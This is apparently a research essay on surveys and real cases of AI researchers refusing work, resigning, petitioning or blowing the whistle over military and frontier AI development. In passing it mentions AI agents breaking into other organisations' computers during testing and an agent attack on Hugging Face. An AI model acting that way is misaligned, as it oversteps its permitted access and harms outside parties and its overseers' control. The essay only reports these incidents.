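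When many organisations share responsibility, it can also happen that none of them acts on it, which *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls an "accountability sink". The actors with the most responsibility also have weak incentives to act. A company that delays a model to test it bears the cost itself, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, argues in a press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026) that laws and treaties may be necessary for this reason. If he is right, researchers who leave safety to their employers are relying on organisations that competition discourages from acting on it.

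Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, from its 2025 survey of AI experts, reports that academics were far more likely than industry experts to lack confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were also more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Industry researchers may know about safeguards that outsiders can't see. They may also think well of companies because they work for one, or have joined one because they already thought well of it.

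A researcher's confidence in a company affects what she thinks she needs to do herself. It doesn't measure how responsible she holds the company, since she can distrust a company and still hold it fully responsible. An engineer who trusts her employer to test a model properly can do her own part and leave the rest to the company with a clear conscience. A professor who distrusts the same company has more reason to intervene but usually has no authority over what it releases. If the Pew result holds for frontier developers, the people best placed to act on doubts about companies are less likely to have them.

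### The coder and the manager

In 2018, the programming site Stack Overflow asked software developers who is ultimately most responsible for code that accomplishes something unethical. *The Reasonable Developer*, a talk by Verbeek-Mast about programmers' ethics, reports that 57.5% chose upper management, 22.8% the person who came up with the idea, and 19.7% the developer who wrote the code. According to Reichel, a blogger who analysed the data, 12,696 respondents chose the developer, which means that about 64,000 people answered the question.

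Even so, 79.6% of respondents said developers have an obligation to consider the ethical implications of their code, and only 6.1% said they don't. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 60% must have accepted the obligation and named someone other than the developer as most responsible. Those answers are compatible. A nurse, for example, can have a duty to question a strange prescription even if the doctor who wrote it deserves most of the blame. Reichel similarly says that he personally considers developers responsible but that, structurally, someone else may bear the ultimate responsibility.

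The respondents were less definite about what the obligation requires. When asked whether they would report unethical code, 46.6% said it depended on what the code was, 35.7% would report it only within the company, 13.1% would report it publicly and 4.6% would not report it. According to Computer Weekly, about 40% would consider writing code for unethical purposes in some circumstances, and most of the others said they would refuse. These answers are hard to apply to AI because respondents may have imagined different kinds of unethical code, such as software that cheats an emissions test or a hidden tracking tool.

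According to freeCodeCamp (2018), the survey's respondents considered developers ultimately responsible for AI safety, although they blamed management for unethical code. They may have assumed that unethical code results from a bad order, and so blamed whoever gave it, but thought of AI safety as a technical problem that nobody intends and that people with technical skill are best placed to prevent. An engineer might therefore accept a duty to make a model safe and still blame her chief executive if the company released it too early.

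Developers may have chosen management partly to protect themselves, in which case outsiders might blame engineers more. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked the British public who bears the most responsibility for such incidents. Most people (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% chose the government, and 7% chose the company whose systems the AI had entered. Another 14% didn't know. People over 65 were somewhat more likely to choose the researchers or engineers, at 21%.

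The public was thus no more inclined to blame individuals than the developers had been. The comparison is rough, because the surveys were years apart and used different examples and lists of answers. YouGov also offered "the company" as a single answer, so respondents did not have to say who within it was to blame. Still, self-protection seems unlikely to be the only reason developers hold management responsible, since people with no engineering job to protect also put most of the responsibility higher up.

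Both surveys made respondents choose one answer. If every developer thought management was 60% responsible and the coder 40%, all of them would choose management, and a reader might conclude that developers consider coders blameless. Separate ratings for managers and coders, like those the Delphi experts gave to types of actor, would have shown how much responsibility respondents assigned to each.

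### Concern about catastrophe and about one's own papers

Surveys seldom ask whether researchers themselves have a duty towards catastrophic risks, but Field (2025) comes close in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Of the 111 AI experts he surveyed, 78% agreed that people who do technical research on AI ought to be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of them were unfamiliar with specific AI safety ideas, so they could agree without a detailed view of how a catastrophe might happen.

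This result is more useful than a risk estimate for understanding responsibility because it is about what researchers ought to do. But being concerned is a modest duty. A researcher could fulfill it by reading one report on catastrophic risks a year, without changing her work. She could also agree with the statement because she thinks safety researchers should be concerned, while seeing no connection to her own work on faster training. Fewer than 78% would probably agree with "I should change my own work if it adds to catastrophic risk", though we can't tell from this survey how many fewer.

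Field found that the experts divided into those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The difference could affect whom they hold responsible. If AI is a tool, it is natural to look first at its user, as people do after a stabbing. If AI could act in ways that no user intended or could stop, its makers are the more obvious choice. Two researchers could therefore agree on every moral principle and still disagree about a maker's responsibility, because they expect the system to do different things.

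In 2020, NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, required every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact. This was one of the few attempts to make researchers consider the consequences of their own work. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an online survey about the requirement. The survey received 50 responses, mostly from people who had submitted papers that year, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Abuhamad and Rheault found that these researchers treated the statement with "nonchalance" and saw it as a "burden", and that most had spent less than two hours on it.

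Two hours is little time to consider the consequences of a project that may have taken a year, but lack of concern is only one possible explanation. NeurIPS gave authors little official guidance, and many had probably never written such a statement. Some may have had little to say, because a proof of how quickly an algorithm converges may have no obvious effects on society, and the guidance allowed for theoretical papers without foreseeable effects. Authors may also have disliked the extra paperwork more than the idea of responsibility. A survey of 50 people isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and this one predates ChatGPT, which made AI's effects on society a common topic.

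The two surveys still suggest why general statements of concern are weak evidence of how researchers act. Researchers can agree in a few seconds, and without consequences, that they should worry about catastrophe, but writing about the possible harm from their own paper takes time, and an honest answer might give a reviewer a reason to object. The people in Field's survey may have been sincere, but they did not have to apply the principle to their own projects.

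### Asking researchers about themselves

None of these surveys measures how responsible a typical AI researcher feels for the effects of her own work. The UCL researchers judged the responsibility of "the people who create AI systems", the Delphi experts that of types of organisation, and Field's respondents that of technical researchers in general. Even the Stack Overflow question was about a developer who has written unethical code, which many respondents presumably thought they had never done.

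A single question such as "How responsible are you for the effects of your work?" would help, but the answers would be hard to interpret. Some researchers might exaggerate their responsibility to sound conscientious or to make their work seem important. Others might play it down to avoid blame, especially if they feared that a court or a journalist could one day read their answers. O'Donovan and colleagues also warn that respondents interpret even carefully designed questions differently, and call for further interviews or similar research on how AI researchers understand responsibility.

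A better questionnaire would ask each respondent to rate, on the same scale, how responsible she, her manager, her employer and her government are for preventing harm, and how much each would be to blame if harm occurred. It would also ask whether she could delay a release, refuse an assignment without losing her job, or report a danger to someone with the power to act. Rating her own responsibility 2 out of 5 might be reasonable for an engineer who could do none of these things, but would be much harder to excuse in a head of research.

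## Surveys of willingness to refuse work, resign or speak out

The best survey evidence of what AI researchers say they would refuse to do is about lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick targets and fire without further human input once switched on. In 2019, about three in ten respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation began work on such weapons. This is weak evidence that many researchers would also refuse to build a model they thought could end in disaster, because most respondents worked at universities and the question named one particular use of AI. Nobody seems to have published a survey of frontier developers' staff with a similar question about catastrophic risk.

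### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference. They emailed 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire.

The team asked about three uses of AI: lethal autonomous weapons for the military, surveillance technologies for intelligence agencies, and algorithms that help the military store and transport supplies. Each respondent saw two, chosen at random, and said whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country working on each. The team then asked only those who opposed the work what they would do if their own organisation decided to take it up. Respondents could choose several actions from a list.

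The table therefore shows how many people chose each action as a percentage of opponents and, in brackets, as a percentage of everyone who was shown that use of AI.

| | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Military logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the question | 306 | 289 | 281 |
| Opposed the work | 225 | 115 | 40 |
| Would avoid the project | 75% (55%) | 74% (29%) | 72% (10%) |
| Would express concern to a superior | 69% (51%) | 72% (29%) | 62% (9%) |
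| Would sign a petition | 61% (45%) | 62% (25%) | 52% (7%) |
| Would speak out publicly | 34% (25%) | 36% (14%) | 22% (3%) |
| Would resign or threaten to | 42% (31%) | 27% (11%) | 18% (2%) |

Of the 524 respondents, 306 saw the question about weapons. About 95 of them said they would resign or threaten to resign over weapons, which is 31% of those who saw the question and 42% of the 225 opponents. The 31% is the better estimate for researchers in general.

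The figures in brackets are also based on the assumption that nobody outside the group of opponents would have acted. This is probably close to true for resignation, but it is a less safe assumption for avoiding the project, because a researcher can accept that her country needs such weapons and still not want to build them herself. The 55% estimate for avoiding weapons work may therefore be too low.

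Among opponents, avoiding the project was about equally popular for all three uses. The share who would resign or threaten to was much lower for surveillance than for weapons, and lower again for logistics, although the logistics figure represents only about seven people. Researchers seem to see avoiding a project as the normal response to work they object to, and resigning as a response to the worst cases. The survey combined resigning and threatening to resign in a single answer. Some people who threaten to resign may hope the threat will work so they can stay, so fewer than 31% may have been prepared to give up their jobs.

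The answers are harder to apply to companies because most respondents worked in academia. Zhang and colleagues put the share at 80%, compared with 68% in a random sample of non-respondents. A third of respondents were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of the non-respondents sampled. Few universities are likely to announce a programme to build autonomous weapons, so many respondents were imagining a situation they would probably never face. Still, researchers in industry opposed weapons work as strongly as those in academia, and were somewhat more opposed to surveillance work. The team did not report separately what each group would do if their employer took on such work.

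Opposition also varied with where people had studied. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the average for weapons work was −1.46 among those with a first degree from Europe and −0.89 among those with one from China. For surveillance, the averages were −0.52 and 0.21. These groups were small, but the difference suggests that a survey drawn mostly from one region could misrepresent what the whole field would refuse.

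### Publication rules and safety research

Researchers can also limit harm by holding back results. In the same survey, 59% agreed that machine learning institutions should practise pre-publication review, 33% disagreed and the rest mostly said they didn't know. The questionnaire defined such review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work that might have adverse impacts. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour and be able to change what they published.

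The 59% who supported pre-publication review endorsed a real constraint, since it could stop them from publishing part of their work. But review would take most authors little time, and it happens after the research is finished. A company that decides not to publish a paper after review still has the model. Review is also less useful at frontier developers if they publish little. A researcher could fully support review without ever turning down an assignment.

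Only 22% of respondents thought that researchers must always share the trained model, while 84% thought they must always share a high-level description of the methods. Respondents who wanted AI safety research to be given more priority were more likely to support review.

Zhang and colleagues report that 68% wanted that higher priority, compared with 47% in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. (AI Impacts' later reports give 49% for 2016.) Some of the rise may come from a change in the definition. The 2016 survey counted only work aimed mainly at reducing risk, as Grace and colleagues later did. The 2019 definition covered making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which almost any engineer would want, even one concerned only about customer complaints over errors.

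The new wording probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because Grace and colleagues found 70% support in 2023 under the older kind of definition. But wanting more safety research doesn't imply a willingness to refuse capabilities work, because most researchers can support safety research as work for other people, funded from elsewhere.

### Contracts with the Pentagon

People in industry were much less inclined to protest when the military work was milder. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), surveyed people with AI skills at American companies about working for the US Department of Defense. It found that 38% felt positive about such work, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative.

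In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one of five contracts, chosen at random, that their employer was considering bidding for. Two were for predicting extreme weather to help with disaster relief, two were for augmented reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle, and one was for back-office administration. 86% were willing to work on the project for disaster relief in the United States, compared with 42% for the headsets in an American combat project.

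Everyone in the experiment, whether or not they supported the contract, also said what they would do if their employer bid for it. Across all five contracts, 36% said they would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid it. Avoiding the project was the most common response to the headset contract. The least common responses overall were resigning or threatening to resign, joining a public protest and speaking out publicly against the bid.

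The tasks in the two surveys were very different, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 31% who would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons. A headset helps a soldier who still decides whether to shoot, while an autonomous weapon makes that decision itself. The employer in the CSET experiment was also only considering a bid, so an employee might reasonably talk to her manager privately before doing anything more drastic. In both surveys, people were more willing to avoid a project than to leave their jobs over it.

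The CSET figures are rough. Aiken and colleagues emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses, a rate of 4%. The 42% who would work on the American combat project were eight people out of 19. The response rate was no different when the team left defence and security out of the invitation, so the subject may not have discouraged people from responding. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the CSET survey with a second one, which also found that most technology professionals were willing to work on Defense Department projects.

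Those who objected didn't always have moral reasons. When Aiken and colleagues asked for the most convincing reason not to work on Pentagon contracts, 59% of respondents mentioned harm, but others mentioned money, bureaucracy or limits on publishing. Someone who avoids a Pentagon contract because she couldn't publish the results might be willing to do equally dangerous work elsewhere.

Nearly all the respondents said they regularly thought about the consequences of the technology they worked on, but only 17% said they always knew who was funding their projects, and most usually didn't know. This makes any kind of refusal harder, because an engineer can't refuse to work for the military if she thinks she is improving image recognition for a warehouse.

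Respondents also ranked who should be responsible for reducing the harm from new AI technologies. Most included individual researchers but put them last, below governments, companies and managers. This fits with their reluctance to resign, since people who hold companies and governments mainly responsible can feel they have done their part by telling a superior.

### People who had already left a job

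The British think tank Doteveryone asked technology workers about past experiences instead of hypothetical situations. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reports its survey of 1,010 people in technology jobs in the UK. The polling company Ipsos Mori ran the survey online in February and March 2019. It found that 287 respondents (28%) had seen decisions at work about a technology that they felt could harm people or society.

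Of the 287, 51% raised their concerns with colleagues, 47% raised them with a manager or human resources, and 29% reported them to an external body. Only 10% did nothing. Fifty-three people (18%), about 5% of the whole sample, left their company as a result of the decision.

The figures were higher for people who worked in AI. Of these, 59% had seen a decision they thought could be harmful, and 27% of those had left their company as a result. That is 16%, or about one in six, of all AI workers in the survey. But only 53 people in the entire survey had left for this reason, so the 16% represents at most a few dozen people.

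An actual departure is better evidence than a promise to leave, but respondents were describing their own motives. Someone who left for more money and also disliked the product might remember the product as the reason. On the other hand, the sample excluded anyone so disillusioned that they left technology altogether. Respondents mostly mentioned harms short of catastrophe, such as addictive features, job losses from automation, weak security and products sold without enough testing.

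Many of those who left may not have needed to. Of those who reported a concern inside or outside the company, 79% said it was resolved satisfactorily, as did 93% of those in AI. Oddly, AI workers were both the most satisfied with the response and the most likely to leave. The questions allowed for more than one incident, so some may have had one problem fixed and left over another. Others may have left without telling anyone why.

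Most British technology workers had never seen a decision they considered harmful, and few of those who had were dealing with anything like an autonomous weapon. The gap between the 5% who had left and the 31% who said they would resign or threaten to is therefore not evidence of hypocrisy.

### Staff of frontier developers

As of early October 2026, no published survey appears to have asked staff of frontier developers whether they would refuse capabilities work because of catastrophic risk. Recent research on these employees has focused on whether they can report a danger.

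The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of employees in AI, worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The listed topics are awareness of concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosure. AIWI plans to publish a report, which could show how many employees know where to take a concern. Because the listed topics do not include refusing work, the report could not show how many would stop working if the company ignored their concern.

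Such a survey has to keep out impostors without scaring off real employees. AIWI makes every question optional, including the name of the employer, and asks about trivial details that only insiders should know. It promises to collect no metadata, but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may be using "metadata" in two different senses, but an employee who already worries about her manager finding out may decide not to respond.

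Interviews suggest that some employees would have trouble even reporting a concern. According to *Call on AI Companies*, part of a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One was uncomfortable asking how it worked. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it, rather than dismissal. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation may be more distrustful than their colleagues, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

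Companies can give a more favourable account of the same systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) contains companies' answers about where people can report concerns. One answer listed a board member or committee, the compliance and legal departments, human resources, an independent third party and the public authorities. Another listed only human resources and the authorities. But a reporting channel doesn't help an engineer who has never heard of it or who thinks she will lose a promotion for using it.

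Internal channels matter because people tend to try them first. *Call on AI Companies* cites US Securities and Exchange Commission data showing that three quarters of the people who received the agency's whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the problem within their organisation. The figure leaves out employees who raised a problem internally and then gave up, because it covers only people who went on to give the regulator useful information.

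Fear of retaliation may also affect how people speak out. Among opponents of autonomous weapons in the 2019 survey, 34% said they would go to the media or speak online under their own name, and 34% said they would do so anonymously. In practice, however, AIWI found that anonymous reporting by insiders at AI companies had recently become far more common than public disclosure.

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government that found significant safety concerns among workers at some leading AI companies. These concerns alone don't show what the workers would refuse to do.

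### Why refusal over weapons may not carry over

The share of researchers who would resign over a kind of work can be split into two parts:

share who would resign = share who oppose the work × share of opponents who would resign.

For weapons, 74% of researchers opposed the work and 42% of those opponents would resign or threaten to, which is about 31% of all researchers. For surveillance, the shares were 40% and 27%, or about 11% of all researchers. Both shares fall when the work is less clearly wrong, and nobody has measured either for frontier capabilities work. In the UCL survey, about 40% of researchers were against developing AI as quickly as possible, but many of them may have wanted slower progress without objecting to the work itself. If 20% opposed the work and were as ready to resign as the opponents of surveillance, only about 5% of all researchers would resign or threaten to,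 though both inputs are guesses.

One reason to expect less opposition to work on general-purpose models than to work on autonomous weapons is that the models have no single use. The question in the 2019 survey specified what the weapon would do and whose military would have it. A general-purpose model, however, may help a doctor read scans and also help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, and an engineer who worked on it may never learn about either. Even on ordinary technology projects, people working in teams may not know what the finished product will be, an employment consultant told Communications of the ACM.

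The moral objection is also different. Many people think it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if it works exactly as designed, so they can reject autonomous weapons without weighing risks against benefits. A researcher who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction usually expects the disaster to come from a failure or from misuse, and she may expect enormous benefits if it doesn't happen. She might decide that the risk is far too high and that she should stop, but she has to weigh it against those benefits first.

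The law can make a similar distinction. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California's general whistleblower statute protects workers who report a breach of the law, but not those who disclose a serious risk to public safety that breaks no law. The statute is therefore more likely to protect an engineer who reports that her company falsified a safety test than one who reports a legal training run she thinks is reckless. Newer laws may protect some disclosures of legal but dangerous conduct, but employees would have to know about those laws and trust them.

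Weapons work is also easier to avoid than work on frontier models. At a large technology company, an engineer who objects to a military contract may be able to move to another product, such as maps. At a frontier developer, many teams contribute to the same few models, so someone who objects to making those models more capable may be able to move only to safety research. Even that may help the company sell its product. Staying off the project, the most common way of objecting in both surveys on military work, would often mean leaving the company there. Fewer people would probably refuse as a result, but those who did would be more likely to resign.

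There are also reasons to expect more refusals over catastrophic risk. The possible harm is far greater than that from any single weapon, and it could include the researcher's own family. Some people joined frontier developers because they were worried about AI, so they may have thought harder than most about when they would leave. Some researchers who wouldn't stop alone might stop if enough people at rival companies did too, and a proposed conditional pledge is based on this idea. The 2019 survey did not include conditional stopping in its list of actions.

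## What researchers and engineers have done in practice

Researchers' actions are harder to fake than survey answers about refusing work, but they are also difficult to count. Outsiders mostly see the acts that people make public, and often have to guess at the motives. Comparing an episode with a survey figure requires knowing what people lost by acting, how many acted, and how many others had the same chance, which is usually unknown.

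### Military contracts at Google

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen reportedly resigned over it. Google then chose not to renew the contract, so most signatories never had to decide whether to leave over it.

A similar dispute began in April 2026, when Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, got more than 250 employees to support a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative proposal, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). He resigned in July, saying the deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate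 human oversight.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who used machine learning to route power through electricity grids, resigned in October. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she had helped organise a demonstration outside the London office in February. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working, which she called a personal sick-out. She objected to military uses of AI, particularly in Gaza, and had little interest in the danger of future superintelligence. Google rejects the premise that its technology is harming civilians. Looking back, Liguori thought that petitions had not been enough and that employees should have gone on strike.

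This dispute is the closest real counterpart to the survey question about autonomous weapons. In 2019, 42% of the researchers who opposed such work said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation took it up. At that rate, about 105 of the 250 petitioners would have resigned or threatened to. Press reports name two people who left, and one of them, Liguori, may not have signed Turner's petition.

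The comparison is somewhat unfair to the petitioners. Google had signed a contract that might allow a use they feared, while the survey described an organisation that had decided to work on the weapons themselves. Few of the 250 probably expected their managers to assign them to the project. People also tend to threaten resignation in private, so outsiders would not hear of most threats. Still, the ratio of resignations to signatures is about as low as it was over Project Maven, eight years earlier.

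### Two employee letters

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (Rodríguez, 2024). According to AI for Less Suffering, they asked companies not to suppress concerns about risk with non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising an employer. They also asked companies to provide a verifiably anonymous way to report such concerns, to let staff raise them with regulators and the public, and not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

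Current employees who signed were criticising the industry that paid them and asking for protection they didn't yet have. Former employees had no job to lose, although some may still have held shares. Only a tiny fraction of the people who worked at these companies signed. The letter was about the freedom to speak, so signatories could continue capabilities work without contradicting it.

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was a much larger effort. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei and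 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The statement did not ask anyone to stop work, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that it did not ask companies to slow down at the time either. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that they wanted the option of a pause later rather than an immediate one. Signatories who went on training models were therefore acting consistently with what they had signed.

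Signing was also unusually safe for employees. The AI blogger Zvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and that OpenAI's endorsement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

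Even so, many signatories withheld their names. An unofficial copy of the list from the day of publication, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, nearly a quarter of the total. Some of the anonymous signatories worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had endorsed the statement. They may just have wanted to avoid emails from strangers. But if so many people prefer anonymity even when their employer agrees with them, fewer researchers might speak out publicly against their own organisation over autonomous weapons than the 25% who said they would.

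The list also shows how much signing depended on the workplace. Anthropic's staff provided 533 of the signatures, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62, although Google and Meta are far larger companies. Anthropic may employ more people who worry about AI, but its staff also had the clearest sign that their leaders would approve. Some signatories, including a recruiter and an account executive, don't build models, while others work on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model.

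The 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" had dozens of times as many signatories as the 2024 letter. Worry had certainly grown by then, since OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only a week earlier. But the 2024 signatories asked companies to give up some of their power over employees, while the 2026 signatories asked the government for help that the companies also wanted. The difference in numbers probably reflects the lower risk of signing in 2026 at least as much as any change in researchers' sense of responsibility.

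### Speaking on camera

In September 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released video interviews in which current and former staff of frontier developers discussed the danger of AI. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, which carried a Reuters report on the project, quotes two of the then-current employees. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

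An employee who says this on video under her own name takes a larger risk than one who adds her name to a list of a thousand. Some interviewees said that AI companies celebrated employees who built new models more than those who urged caution. If they are right, speaking up can slow a career even if no manager punishes anyone for it.

Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, writes that the speakers tended to be former employees because current ones face cultural pressure to keep quiet and sometimes lack permission to talk, especially at Anthropic. But a few weeks earlier, when Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted that Coxon was right and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A senior researcher may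 have more freedom to say such things than a new engineer.

Ceron Uribe and Hubinger both work on alignment. The videos would be more informative about the gap between researchers' stated views on risk and their conduct if they included many people who work on capabilities and plan to continue.

### Resigning

Coxon did capabilities work. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight former employees of frontier developers. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) contrasts him with earlier researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned after years of work and had presumably kept their shares.

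He still held shares in OpenAI, and Zvi notes in *AI #195* that he later pledged to donate his equity. But because he had given up the Anthropic shares, he could say that he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. That answered a common suspicion that AI companies' warnings are a form of advertising. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after his post, although the companies' chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown.

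Robert O'Callahan, a senior software engineer at Google, resigned a few weeks later. His team at DeepMind was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. He wrote that he had enjoyed the work and liked his colleagues, but "I think AI is already progressing too fast, so I had to quit." Coxon, O'Callahan and Liguori had all signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July.

Other well-publicised departures are weaker evidence of refusal because the people who left worked on safety. Their leaving may be a strong protest, but it doesn't make their employer's models less capable and could make them less safe. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several researchers who built safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic left within about a week in February 2026. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando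 modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026), he said that the company had kept training and releasing dangerous models while publishing warnings about them. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, adds that Robinson wasn't especially worried about existential risk.

The same month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of leaking information about its experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that the accusations now seem to be false. Whether or not they were, the researchers' colleagues could see that being suspected of a leak might get them fired. The essay also warns that an employee who complains internally and then goes to the press is easy to identify, because managers remember the complaint. Most people would consider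 it more responsible to try internal channels first, but doing so makes it riskier to go public later.

The table ranks these acts roughly by cost, from lowest to highest.

| Act | What the person risked or lost | Who did it | Who else could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing "Pacing the Frontier" | Very little at companies that endorsed it | 1,134 people on the first day | Any employee of a frontier developer |
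| Petitioning Google over a military contract | Some goodwill from managers | Thousands in 2018, more than 250 in 2026 | Any Google employee |
| Signing the "Right to Warn" letter | Goodwill, and possibly a job or shares | More than a dozen people | Current and former staff of AI companies |
| Giving Palisade an interview while still employed | Goodwill, and possibly a job | At least two people | Current staff of frontier developers |
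| Resigning after two or more years | Salary and future shares | Turner and Liguori, among others | Longer-serving staff |
| Resigning before any shares vest | Salary and every share from that job | Coxon | Recent recruits |

Far fewer people took the actions that required more personal sacrifice. The order is only approximate, because the same action is harder on some people than on others. A well-known researcher who resigns can probably find another job within weeks, whereas an engineer whose visa depends on her employer might have to leave the country. Resigning is also easier for someone who has made a fortune from her shares than for someone with a new mortgage.

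Several people who resigned had first tried less drastic forms of protest. Turner organised a petition and wrote a proposal, and Liguori spent about a year organising. Someone who has only signed a letter may therefore still be deciding whether to resign. A count taken in July 2026 would have included Coxon and O'Callahan among the people who signed and stayed.

### Acts that nobody counts

The number of public resignations is a minimum count of the people who have left over concerns about their company's effect on the world. Shaya Zarkesh, who had worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic and then led a research infrastructure team, left in about August 2026. He gave no public reason until late November, when he wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) that he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Without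 the letter, his departure would have looked like an ordinary job change. He also says that few people leave Anthropic, which limits how many similar cases there can be at that company.

Some departing employees have a financial reason to stay silent. The commentary by 不懂经 says that companies may let them keep vested shares only if they sign a non-disparagement agreement. For someone with valuable shares, speaking out could then cost far more than resigning. The people who leave with the strongest objections may therefore have agreed not to voice them.

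Refusals inside a company are even harder to see. Counts of signatures or resignations leave them out, along with other internal disagreements over safety. An engineer might ask for a different project and give her manager some other reason, or she might move to a safety team. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic recently reassigned a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety, but outsiders can't tell which of them asked to move and which followed instructions. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reports that more than two dozen sources described disagreements over safety at OpenAI and Anthropic to Axios in November 2026, and that some researchers at the companies had called for a pause in training.

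People who never take the job are the hardest to count. A doctoral student who turns down an offer from a frontier developer because she thinks its work is reckless has refused capabilities work just as O'Callahan did, and has given up a large salary, but no newspaper will report it. Liguori considered not returning to DeepMind after her maternity leave because of the news from Gaza. If she had stayed at home, her colleagues would probably have assumed that she wanted more time with her child.

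These omissions understate how common refusal is, but a careless count can overstate it. Infobae reports that at least 14 senior people left OpenAI in 2026. They included managers of operations and products, and nothing shows that all of them left in protest. The eight former employees featured in *New York Magazine* left in different years and for different reasons. Some feared losing control of AI, some opposed military work, and others thought they could study unemployment better from outside a company.

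### How far to discount stated intentions

Thirty-one percent of researchers say they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons. Two rough comparisons give very different estimates of how many would actually leave.

The dispute at Google gives the lower estimate of the share of people who leave after saying they would. Two people are publicly known to have left, about 2% of the roughly 105 expected from the 42% figure. Doteveryone's 2019 survey of British technology workers gives the higher estimate. Of the respondents who had seen a decision at work that they thought could do harm, 18% said they had left their company over it. If 42% of such people would have said beforehand that they would leave, a little over two fifths of them did so.

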